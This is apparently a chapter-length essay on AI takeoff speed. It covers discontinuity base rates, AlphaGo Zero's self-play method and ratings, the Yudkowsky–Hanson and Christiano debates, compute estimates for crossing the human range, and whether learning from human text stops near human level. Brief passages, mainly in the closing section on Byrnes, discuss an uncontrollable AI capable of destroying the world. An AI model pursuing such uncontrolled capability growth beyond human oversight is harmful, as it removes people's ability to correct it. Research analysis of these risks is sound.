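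Ten large discontinuities are few for a search that goes back to the Egyptian pyramids, particularly since the researchers favoured trends in which they suspected a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* therefore treats the base rate of such discontinuities as low. On that basis, a forecaster who knew only that AI is a technology should consider a jump of this size unlikely at any particular moment.

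The counts leave out one kind of event that matters to Yudkowsky, in which a measure goes from zero to something. AI Impacts treats these cases, such as the first scooter, separately because every measure must start somewhere. The first powered flight and the first self-sustaining chain reaction look most dramatic when described as a change from zero. The ability to do AI research without people might belong with these cases if AI either has it or lacks it, but it belongs on an existing curve if earlier systems can already do part of the work.

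A large jump on one measure can also have a small effect on the world. The transatlantic telegraph cut the time to send a message across an ocean from days to minutes, yet the world economy did not jump. Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* explains this by arguing that flight and nuclear weapons depended on a few simple physical principles, while the world economy and computer performance depend on many interacting parts. If an economy consists of 100 equally important industries and one of them grows tenfold overnight, total output rises by only 9%.

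The same fact fits Yudkowsky's expectation that output will stay near its trend until an AI can bypass the rest of the economy. Past data can't show whether he is right, because no earlier invention could replace all the people and firms around it.

AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* reviews the arguments that AI will be an exception to the usual pattern of gradual progress and finds none of them compelling. It adds that many people who have thought about the subject still give local takeoff a substantial probability, so it may be missing a good argument. This seems a fair reading of the record. It makes a discontinuity unlikely by default, and anyone who expects one has to explain what is unusual about AI.

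### Where the gradualist objection is strongest

Christiano's argument from history is stronger in some fields than in others. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he explained that the more people have searched an area, the more confident he is that any large improvement will take a lot of work. He considered this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. As Yudkowsky understood Christiano's view, the exception was that a valuable secret could remain hidden if the industry was tiny and the invention was almost worthless by itself. Cotra agreed with that description.

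The gradualist objection is therefore strongest if the first AI able to do AI research alone comes from a method that many people already work on. They will have found most of the easy improvements, sold the weaker versions and learned to copy one another. If it comes from a method that only a few people have tried, and that has produced nothing worth selling, there may be no useful weaker version and no competitor close behind. Christiano accepted a version of this point in 2021, saying that if AI that improves AI developed the way AlphaZero did, the change would be extremely fast. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and Go entirely by self-play.

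## What self-play in Go showed about crossing the human range

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Computers stayed weak at it long after they had become strong at chess. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that nobody could find rules of thumb that worked for Go, so programs had to learn from records of games or from self-play. DeepMind's programs used both, and between October 2015 and October 2017 they went from beating a professional player to playing far better than any human. AlphaZero, the subject of Christiano's concession, was a later program in the same series.

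### How AlphaGo Zero learned

For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one neural network to imitate human experts by predicting their moves, then improved it with reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner of games that the first one played against itself. During a match, the program used both networks to guide a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves. To help judge a position, it also played fast, rough games from that position to the end. This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one in March 2016.

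AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that takes a board position as input and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, a prediction of the winner between −1 and +1. The network starts with random parameters, so its first games are close to random play. Training then repeats five steps.

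1. From the current position, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates v there, and the program adds that estimate to the running average for every move along the line.
2. The program counts how many simulations began with each move. These shares, called π, usually favour much better moves than p does, because they include the results of looking ahead. The program uses them to choose its move, then does the same for the other side.
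3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. After every 1,000 training updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games.

Within a simulation, the program picks the move a in position s with the highest value of

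$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried it, and c sets how much to explore. The second term is large for moves that the network likes but the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks with each visit. A move that keeps turning out badly therefore loses its share of the simulations, even if the network liked it at first.

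The fourth step lowers the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

in which the last term keeps the parameters small. Suppose a position has only three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The search discovers that the second move captures a large group of stones, so 400 simulations start with the first move, 1,000 with the second and 200 with the third. The target π is then 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The middle term of the loss is 1.73, and it would fall to 0.90, its minimum, if the network's probabilities matched the target. After training, the network prefers the second move before any search takes place, and the next search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

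This is a feedback loop, but a much narrower one than Good's intelligence explosion. The network's parameters improve, while the search procedure, the network's design and the training rule stay as DeepMind's engineers wrote them. The engineers also supplied the rules, the scoring system and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its meaning. They tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. A good deal of human research went into the loop before it started, although the description "no human data" is accurate.

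### Training time, ratings and computing power

DeepMind's first full run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After three hours, the program chased captures greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals of influence and territory. After 36 hours, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Unlike people, who learn ladders (long capturing sequences) among their first lessons, the program learned them much later in training.

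Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves from human games. This network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The network trained on human games still predicted professional moves more accurately (54% against 49%), so AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player while playing less like a human.

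A second run used a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The ratings below are on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means the stronger player should win about 75% of games. AlphaGo Master is an intermediate version that beat top professionals 60–0 online. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| Version | Date | Start of training | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
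|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | October 2017 | Random play | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which implies about 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89. Master used Zero's learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept some hand-designed inputs. It was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, so most of the improvement since the Lee Sedol match came with the new algorithm and network, and a smaller part with the removal of human data. In a separate test, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

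The program used the four TPUs in the table to play a match, but training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move and an assumed 200 moves a game, one machine would have needed about 12 years to play the 4.9 million games of the shorter run. Finishing in three days would have taken about 1,500 such machines in parallel. AlphaGo Zero was fast partly because a very large company could supply that much hardware.

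### The exchange of October 2017

Yudkowsky responded within days of the announcement in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He counted the program as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge and specialised components from many companies would prevent one project from gaining ability rapidly. AlphaGo Zero played better than its predecessors with a simpler design and without centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead of everyone else, because of either special chips or unusual expertise.

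He especially emphasized the speed. In about two years, Go programs went from never threatening a professional to being so strong that their developers lost interest in the contest. His 2008 argument was mostly about AI that improves itself, but in Go, better design was enough to produce something that looked like "foom". He admitted that he hadn't predicted this and had lost money betting against it.

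Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all its own experience. He replied that people had needed centuries to learn the game under the same conditions. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress had to assume that the wider world contains many facts that AI cannot learn quickly, even though people pass them on to each other. He wanted them to state that assumption openly so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

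Hanson answered that the dispute was about how fast one system could improve, relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as wide as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition, but doubted that it was the last tool general intelligence would need, or even close to the last. In his experience, most real software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. He therefore thought one more tool was weak evidence about whether a general system would be simple, and that the complexity of broad systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

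Two months later, DeepMind showed that the method worked beyond Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero, given only the rules and starting from random play, reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) within 24 hours. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a champion program that relied on decades of specialised work, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong.

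This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a simple method can replace a lot of specialised knowledge. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's view, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and all three are contests with clear rules, which suit self-play far better than most jobs do. But Hanson's reply makes his view too hard to test. If no success in a narrow field counts for much, strong evidence against his view can come only from broad systems, and by the time they exist it may be late for a warning.

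### How much computing power the human range takes

Elapsed time is a poor guide to other AI systems, because a developer can shorten a training run by using more chips. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the increase in computing power instead. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations, a unit of spread within a group. If Go skill follows a bell curve among 100,000 players, the thousandth best is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median and the best is about 4.3.

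Greenblatt read two points off the learning curve of the three-day run. The program's rating was 2,400 at about hour 15, roughly that of the thousandth-best human, and 4,000 at about hour 40, somewhat better than the best human. He counts this gain as 1.9 standard deviations. If the hardware did the same amount of work each hour, the total computation grew by a factor of 40/15, or about 2.7, which is 0.43 orders of magnitude. Dividing 1.9 by 0.43 gives about 4.5 standard deviations per order of magnitude. Greenblatt calls this "closer to 4" and, after allowing for several problems, settles on 2 to 4.

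The paper's text supports the upper point. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee, rated 3,739, after 36 hours, so a rating near 4,000 at hour 40 is plausible. AlphaGo Zero was probably above every human by then, since *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post on AlphaZero, puts the best human more than 1,500 points below the final 5,185. The lower point depends on reading the curve by eye, and the estimate is sensitive to that reading. If the program had reached 2,400 at hour 10, the increase in computing power would be fourfold and the estimate would drop to 3.2.

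In a related comment, Greenblatt applied his range to a larger gap, from a skilled human at 2 standard deviations above the median to a strongly superhuman system at 7.5, which is 3 standard deviations above the best human. He estimated that crossing those 5.5 standard deviations would take 30 to 300 times more computing power. Exact division gives a wider range, from 24 to 560 times.

For AI systems that match top human professionals, he expects a smaller gain of about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, so the same 5.5 standard deviations would require 4.6 factors of ten. The last column below uses his estimate that AI currently gains about 1.2 factors of ten a year in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

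| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Factors of ten needed for 5.5 | Total increase | Years at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 24 times | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 560 times | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 38,000 times | 3.8 |

At this pace, crossing the human range takes more than a year, even with returns as high as in Go. AlphaGo Zero crossed it in about a day because the machines were already running and nobody had to find a better algorithm during training. A developer that already uses most of its chips for its first human-level system would have to wait for more chips or better methods, unless AI had by then made the search for those methods much faster.

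Greenblatt gives several caveats about the Go figure. Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, because developers change the size of the training steps during the run and because no single network size is ideal for every stage. The 40-day run, which used a larger network, seems to have needed more computing power to reach the same ratings. He also guesses that the original AlphaGo crossed the human range more slowly. Returns might be closer to 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase for a program that cannot search while it plays. Without search, simply playing the move it gave the highest probability, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, which is 2,130 points below the full program.

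His figure of 1.2 is no firmer, and he gives it "huge error bars". It rests mainly on language models. GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. He raised the estimate a little because of the Go data and because the correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests larger returns. The figure also assumes that each tenfold gain brings three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed. He meant it for systems already near the top of the human range, so applying it to the whole climb from skilled human level is a rough comparison. The choice of precedent still matters a great deal, since 24 times and 38,000 times would imply very different takeoffs.

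### Why the same crossing took decades and a day

Game programs took decades to cross the human range. According to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, the first Go program dates from 1968. Programs probably played better than human beginners by 1987 and passed the best human in 2017, a crossing of more than 30 years. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from a beginner's rating of about 800 to the highest human rating on record, 2,882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. Draughts programs took about 38 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). Scott Alexander once found the argument for a quick crossing convincing, but these histories changed his mind. He notes in *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse* that Go programs had improved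 fairly gradually before AlphaGo made a big leap.

The two descriptions are consistent because people took decades to find a good method and build fast enough computers, while the finished method took a day to run. Every new run starts from random play and crosses the whole human range again. Earlier programs had already used self-play to reach master level at backgammon in the 1990s and a weak amateur level at Go. DeepMind added search inside the training loop, better networks and far more computing power.

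The answer also depends on how wide the human range is taken to be. Go programs took over 30 years to get from beginner to champion level. By Christiano's account, the best programs had already reached a strong amateur level in 2012, so getting from there to champion level took only about five years. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he estimated that programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year before AlphaGo. The rise from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero was about 1,000 points a year. Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind had finished about ten years ahead of the old trend, which is a substantial discontinuity by Grace's measure.

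Some of that lead came from hardware. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its records mix very different machines, from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to 1,202 processors for AlphaGo's match in October 2015. Ratings from self-play also tend to exaggerate differences between versions of one program, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie their scale to human players. The break in trend remains after correcting for both hardware and self-play ratings.

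Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say that each round of training improved the program by a small amount, so the run contained no jump. People following the training saw steady progress, but the public saw only a few finished programs, months apart. The public had some warning because DeepMind had shown versions trained first on human games before it announced one that was not. If the first serious run of a new method already had ample hardware, and nobody had released a weaker version, outsiders could see the whole crossing of the human range as a single event.

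### Yudkowsky's later revision

By 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he had argued in their debate. Systems that handle many kinds of task had needed surprisingly little design complexity, and they improved quickly when developers just gave them more computing power. Hanson had demanded evidence from broad systems, and these results address that demand more directly than Go did.

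It also changed Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff. He had once thought that fast gains would require recursive self-improvement or similar techniques. He could now imagine developers scaling a system somewhat past human level without them, so that capability rose fast well before any "foom" began. This made it more plausible to him that AI could spend a while at levels that were general and useful but short of superintelligence. He said it was unclear whether such an interval would help.

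## Whether learning from human text stops near human level

The broad systems that changed Yudkowsky's picture of takeoff were mostly language models, which learn very differently from AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, so the level of the best human had no special significance for it. A language model learns to predict what people write. According to the ceiling claim, it gains human abilities quickly and then slows down, because its training data contain few examples of anything better.

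For example, a weak model can learn algebra from millions of competent explanations. Texts by the most brilliant mathematicians are much rarer, and there are none by anyone far more capable. A model that predicted human text perfectly would write algebra as people do, mistakes included. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a core limitation of imitation learning, because an algorithm reproduces its demonstrators' flaws unless it allows for them.

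If learning from human text does stop near human level, takeoff is probably gradual. Developers train on much the same text, so their models reach similar levels, and companies can sell near-human systems for years before anyone has a far better one. Those systems would help with AI research, but that wouldn't necessarily make AI improve quickly again. If they found a way to train models twice as efficiently, the next model would predict the same human text a little better, which would add little ability if the previous model was already close to the ceiling. In Bostrom's terms, optimization power would have risen, but so would recalcitrance. Research would speed up roughly as if the field had hired a great many good human researchers. To go much further, the systems would have to find something besides human text to learn from.

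### The data argument of 2023

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reframes the ceiling claim as an argument about the resources needed to exceed human level. A hypothetical language model large enough to simulate a person with an IQ of 1,000, if such a number means anything, would still mostly simulate ordinary people, because ordinary people wrote its training data. It would have some superhuman abilities. For example, it could learn to write text in one pass that matches the quality of encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, which groups of people write slowly and revise many times. According to the essay, this would be useful, but the gains would probably run out.

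Developers could try to make a model extrapolate beyond the human text it learned from. A small amount of that text is by people with IQs up to about 160, a score that roughly one person in 30,000 reaches. The essay estimates that a model could extrapolate from this to probably 180 and maybe 200, and generously allows for 240. Some effects of greater intelligence are easy to extrapolate, such as solving familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. It is much harder to predict how someone would solve problems that no weaker mind has solved, or what a genius would achieve after growing up among equals and studying the work of equally brilliant predecessors.

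To get beyond an IQ of 240, the model would need new examples, and only simulated people with an IQ of 240 would be available to write them. The essay estimates the resources this would require in four steps.

1. Simulating someone with an IQ of 240 takes at least 2.4 times as many parameters as simulating someone with an IQ of 100.
2. By the "Chinchilla" scaling law, the best amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the larger model needs 2.4 times as much text.
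3. Each token also costs 2.4 times as much to write, so the new text costs 2.4², or 5.76, times as much as it would cost to simulate the writing of the original internet.
4. More generally, making the agents k times smarter multiplies the cost by k². If the available computing power grows only k-fold, each generation takes k times as long as the one before.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Under the table's assumptions, each generation is 1.5 times smarter than the last, and the first step, from an IQ of 240 to 360, takes one year.

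| Growth in computing power per generation | 240 to 360 | 360 to 540 | 540 to 810 | 810 to 1,215 | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k (1.5 times) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| k² (2.25 times) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| k³ (3.4 times) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 2.4 |

In the bottom row, the total never exceeds three years, however many generations follow. The same data requirement is therefore compatible with either a slowdown or an intelligence explosion. The author admits choosing the exponent in the top row to get an interesting result, and also expects computing power to grow much faster than this at first, fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, and to slow only when hardware approaches physical limits. This concession greatly weakens the argument against a hard takeoff just above human level.

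The 2.4 is also a guess. IQ measures how a person ranks among other people, so a score of 240 doesn't mean 2.4 times as much of anything. Writing the text doesn't necessarily take most of the computation, either. A model needs only about a third as much computation to write a token as to train on one, so a developer with enough for the training also has enough for the writing. But if the simulated authors write ten tokens for each one they keep, writing takes more than three times as much computation as training. Some of them would also have to be scientists reporting real experiments, and the calculation leaves out the cost and duration of those experiments. The experiments seem the most durable part of the argument, because faster chips do little to shorten them.

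Another objection is that smarter systems might need less data. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested this, and people learn from far fewer words than language models do. The essay answers that people inherit specialised brain structures and also learn from their senses. It adds that a model's reasoning does not improve the procedure that trains it. But near-human systems could help researchers invent a more efficient procedure, and the human brain is some evidence that one exists. The essay replies that any smarter mind would still need a body of knowledge suited to its level, and its guess is that the resources needed to produce that knowledge would grow by between k² and k³.

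### New data, speed and copies

The author later added a significant exception for fields where a computer can check answers with little computation. In mathematics, a model can write a thousand attempted proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof checker can reject every faulty one. If five pass, those five are correct, however weak the model that wrote them, and they can become training data that no person has written. The author thought this might produce mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 long before comparable scientists, but doubted that it would cover every skill an intelligence explosion requires. RLVR works on the same principle, so its results are direct evidence about whether that doubt was justified.

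AI could also transform research without doing better work than the best human. Critics of the data argument imagine many copies of one model doing theoretical work tens or hundreds of times faster than people, which could compress decades of AI theory and chip design into a year. If that work produced a training method that did not depend on human text, the ceiling would no longer apply. The essay accepts that cheap agents with an IQ of 240 would bring very fast growth, and disputes only that it would keep accelerating.

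Experiments limit how much thinking speed helps. Suppose a human researcher spends a week planning a training run that takes three weeks, and half of such runs succeed. An AI plans the same kind of run in an hour, and three-quarters of its runs succeed. Working on one run at a time, the human averages a success every 56 days and the AI one about every 28. The AI plans more than a hundred times faster but has only twice as many successes. More copies of the AI would help if there were chips for more experiments, but those chips cost the same whether a human or an AI designs the run.

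### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the idea that human text can teach only human abilities. He imagines a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever writes the entry "3,127, 53, 59" only has to multiply. A model processing the entry from left to right has to factor 3,127 to predict the rest. With large enough primes, no known factoring method would be fast enough, although writing the entry would still be easy.

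Much ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports an event that perhaps nobody could have predicted. The writers learned these things from the world rather than working them out. People also spend hours revising text that a model must predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Predicting which mistake a particular person will make also takes more understanding than making it. Yudkowsky concludes that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level.

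This conclusion is right about the objective, but it doesn't show that training will produce the ability or that anyone could use it. Suppose a model learned to predict experimental results that no scientist could foresee, and this improved its score by 5 units on one token in every 100,000. Its average score would improve by only 0.00005 units per token, so training would favour the ability very weakly compared with thousands of more common patterns. Abilities such as factoring very large numbers might never develop, because a half-finished method doesn't improve prediction.

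Critics also point out that a difficult task may not produce a useful result. Imitating a chimpanzee perfectly might take superhuman intelligence, but the imitation would still behave like a chimpanzee. Likewise, a model might understand a subject better than any author and still write what a typical author would have written. Defenders answer that further training or direct inspection of the network might draw out this understanding.

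The chimpanzee comparison is strongest for text whose content the author invents, such as a proposed theory or a machine design. Predicting records of the outside world can be useful in itself. For example, someone could describe an experiment nobody has run and ask the model to continue with the results. The best continuation depends on what the experiment would find, not on how clever the paper's author is. Human text could therefore teach a model to forecast some things better than people can, while the model's own proposals stayed closer to human level.

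One later reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers had added machine-written data and reinforcement learning to their training on human text. The claim that learning from human text stops near human level still matters for working out which part of a modern system's progress comes from human examples and which part needs another source.

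### Models that outperform the people they copy

Under certain conditions, the ceiling is a mathematical fact. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a predictor that learns from k demonstrators, each equally likely to have supplied any example. If f_i(y | x) is the probability that demonstrator i gives answer y to question x, a perfect predictor learns their average,

$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x).$$

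Its expected reward R is the average of theirs, so it cannot exceed the best demonstrator's:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i).$$

However, this holds only if the predictor chooses answers with the probabilities it has learned. Developers can lower its "temperature", a setting that makes it favour its most probable answers. Suppose that in some chess position, players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six worse ones. The predictor learns a probability of 0.4 for the best move and 0.1 for each of the others. At a temperature of 1 it plays the best move 40% of the time, like the players, but near 0 it plays it every time. The low temperature works like a vote among the players, in which their scattered errors cancel out. If 60% of them had made the same mistake, the predictor would make that mistake every time.

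Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small transformers to predict the text of the games, without giving them the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. With the temperature near 0, the first two models reached ratings of around 1,500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not surpass the players in its data.

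The gain came from avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the 1,000 model's estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble an error-prone 2,000. Stronger players' moves also varied less in the positions the researchers could compare, so a vote had less to correct. The researchers say the result is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. If the pattern holds elsewhere, this kind of gain shrinks as the demonstrators improve, which fits the ceiling claim well.

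In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied two further ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the errors again cancelled out, and the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at low temperature.

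In another experiment, the experts had specialities and mostly wrote about what they knew. Each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate. It had pooled their knowledge, as a chatbot does when it can discuss both law and cryptography. Pooling requires experts to write more often about subjects they understand than about those they don't, but it doesn't require a majority vote.

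The hardest test required the model to combine facts known to different experts. For example, it might have to say where a book's author was born when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew the author's birthplace. After training on 80,000 combined facts that individual experts did know, a model with a billion parameters answered 34% of the new questions correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Rephrasing the individual facts in varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it above 60%. Some of this gain is new ability in a limited sense, because no single expert could have given the answers. But the model discovered no fact missing from the experts' combined knowledge, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

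*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) comes closer to discovery. Gray trained a small transformer on rows of zeros and ones, where each new cell is 1 if three cells in the row above contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never directly scored the model's prediction for one of them. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which should give 1. The patterns most like it, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a method that relies on similarity gets the answer wrong.

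The hidden answer still affected later rows. If the model guessed 0 after 111 and built the next row on that guess, it made errors at places that Gray did score. The model recovered the missing rule in 47 of 60 runs with long training, but in only 8 of 80 with a shorter schedule. This result shows that transformers can do more than imitate similar examples. The model did not succeed by averaging out errors, since the data contained none. But it did not surpass its source, because the correct rule had generated the data, and two rows of predictions contained enough information to determine the missing answer. Unlike ordinary pretraining, the main experiment trained the model through several steps of its own predictions, but a similar ability appeared in a second test, which used chains of operations on numbers and ordinary next-token training.

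These experiments indicate that a model trained on human text can surpass the best individual author. It can correct people's independent errors, combine their specialist knowledge and sometimes infer what their writing only implies. Since much research consists of combining ideas from separate fields, a model that did this reliably could be a better scientist than any one person. There is still little evidence that models can make inferences that would take humanity well beyond what it already knows, and all the models in these tests were small.

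### Copying a skill and copying how it improves

A thought experiment about AlphaZero distinguishes copying a player's current skill from copying the process that improves it. Suppose engineers train AlphaZero to play chess at an Elo rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, then stop and train another network on its moves. The second network can probably learn to play at about 2,500. If AlphaZero resumed self-play, it could climb to 3,500. Would the second network also have acquired the process that lets AlphaZero improve?

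To make the test fairer, the engineers could give the second network examples from every stage of AlphaZero's progress, from random play up to a rating of 2,500. They would then freeze its parameters and have it continue the sequence without any self-play. Sceptics of imitation learning are confident that it would not reach 3,500. The examples show what AlphaZero played at each stage, but AlphaZero improved by searching ahead, finishing games and adjusting its parameters millions of times. A large enough network could in principle do all of that internally, but it is hard to see how ordinary training would produce such a network.

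One reply is that a language model could write out the search as text. A Go position with a value estimate for each point takes several hundred tokens, so a context of 200,000 tokens fits about 200 positions, enough for 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model could use the results to correct its estimate of the original position, and further training could teach it to predict the corrected estimate without searching. This might well work, though inefficiently. But the model would be learning from its own search and its parameters would keep changing, so it would no longer be a frozen copy of a weaker player.

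AlphaGo Zero learned partly by imitation, but its network imitated its own search, which improved as the network did. Any ceiling therefore comes from learning from a fixed source of examples, not from the prediction objective itself.

Human researchers also improve without anyone better to imitate. A group of mathematicians could spend a month with only pens and paper and come out knowing more mathematics. Supporters of imitation learning argue that a sufficiently faithful copy of a person would also learn the way that person does. Sceptics accept that a language model can imitate, within its context, how people work things out over seconds, but doubt that it can imitate how someone masters a new field over months.

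Human text records the results of learning much better than the process, so it gives an imitator limited help with the process itself. A published proof rarely includes the months of failed attempts, or the changes in the mathematician's brain that made the successful attempt possible. Longer contexts and fuller records of people at work would narrow this gap. But a system that has to go beyond those records also needs a way to retain what it learns and to tell its good ideas from its bad ones. The rules of chess provide a quick and reliable test of ideas, but most research has no comparable test.

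## The argument that a new kind of reinforcement learning system would improve suddenly

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, accepts that learning from human text has a ceiling and expects a hard takeoff to come from another kind of AI. He thinks somebody will eventually build "brain-like AGI", his term for a system that learns the way the human brain does. In his view, it would go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less.

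Byrnes sketched this view in 2022. He thought model-based RL could lead to an AI that mulls problems over and acts on its ideas, and that training it would eventually take only modest amounts of chips and money. He asked how long this approach would take, once it attracted a very large share of the field's attention and investment, to become capable of producing an uncontrollable AI that could destroy the world. He found a couple of years entirely plausible, and also zero, but ten years seemed implausibly long to him. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the full argument, which has four premises.

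1. Language models will never reach superintelligence, even with RLVR and other additions.
2. The human brain shows that a far more powerful and efficient learning method exists, and that its core is fairly simple.
3. This method is a form of model-based RL, and it gets no human-level ability by copying people.
4. Whatever lets such a system climb to human level will therefore carry it well past that level, with little further research.

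Byrnes states the first premise without defending it and says events will probably settle it soon. To support the last premise, he compares the new system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human but very little more to make strongly superhuman. He also sees plenty of room above the human level. An artificial brain could have more neurons, run faster and care more about ideas than status, and its copies could share what they learn.

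### Byrnes's figures

Byrnes guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run would pass both levels, perhaps within the same week. He also guesses that training from scratch will take about one gaming GPU's worth of computing power, and that the new method is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

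The resulting system might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example, because the subject never came up in its training. But after a day of reading and experimenting, it would understand the subject more deeply than any human expert does.

Byrnes contrasts his research figure with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters in which language models take over AI research. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in that scenario. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. Doing a million person-years in one year would take 100,000 researchers who each work ten times as fast as a human, and only AI could supply that much labour. The *AI 2027* takeoff therefore requires recursive self-improvement, while Byrnes thinks ordinary effort would be enough for his because he expects what Bostrom's formula calls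 recalcitrance to be low.

He thinks AI systems could do AI research near the end of the process, but that this would only shorten an already short period. Here he disagrees with both Yudkowsky and the gradualists. In his view, an AI could do excellent AI research only because of a general competence that already made it formidable at everything else, so the critical step would be over before self-improvement began.

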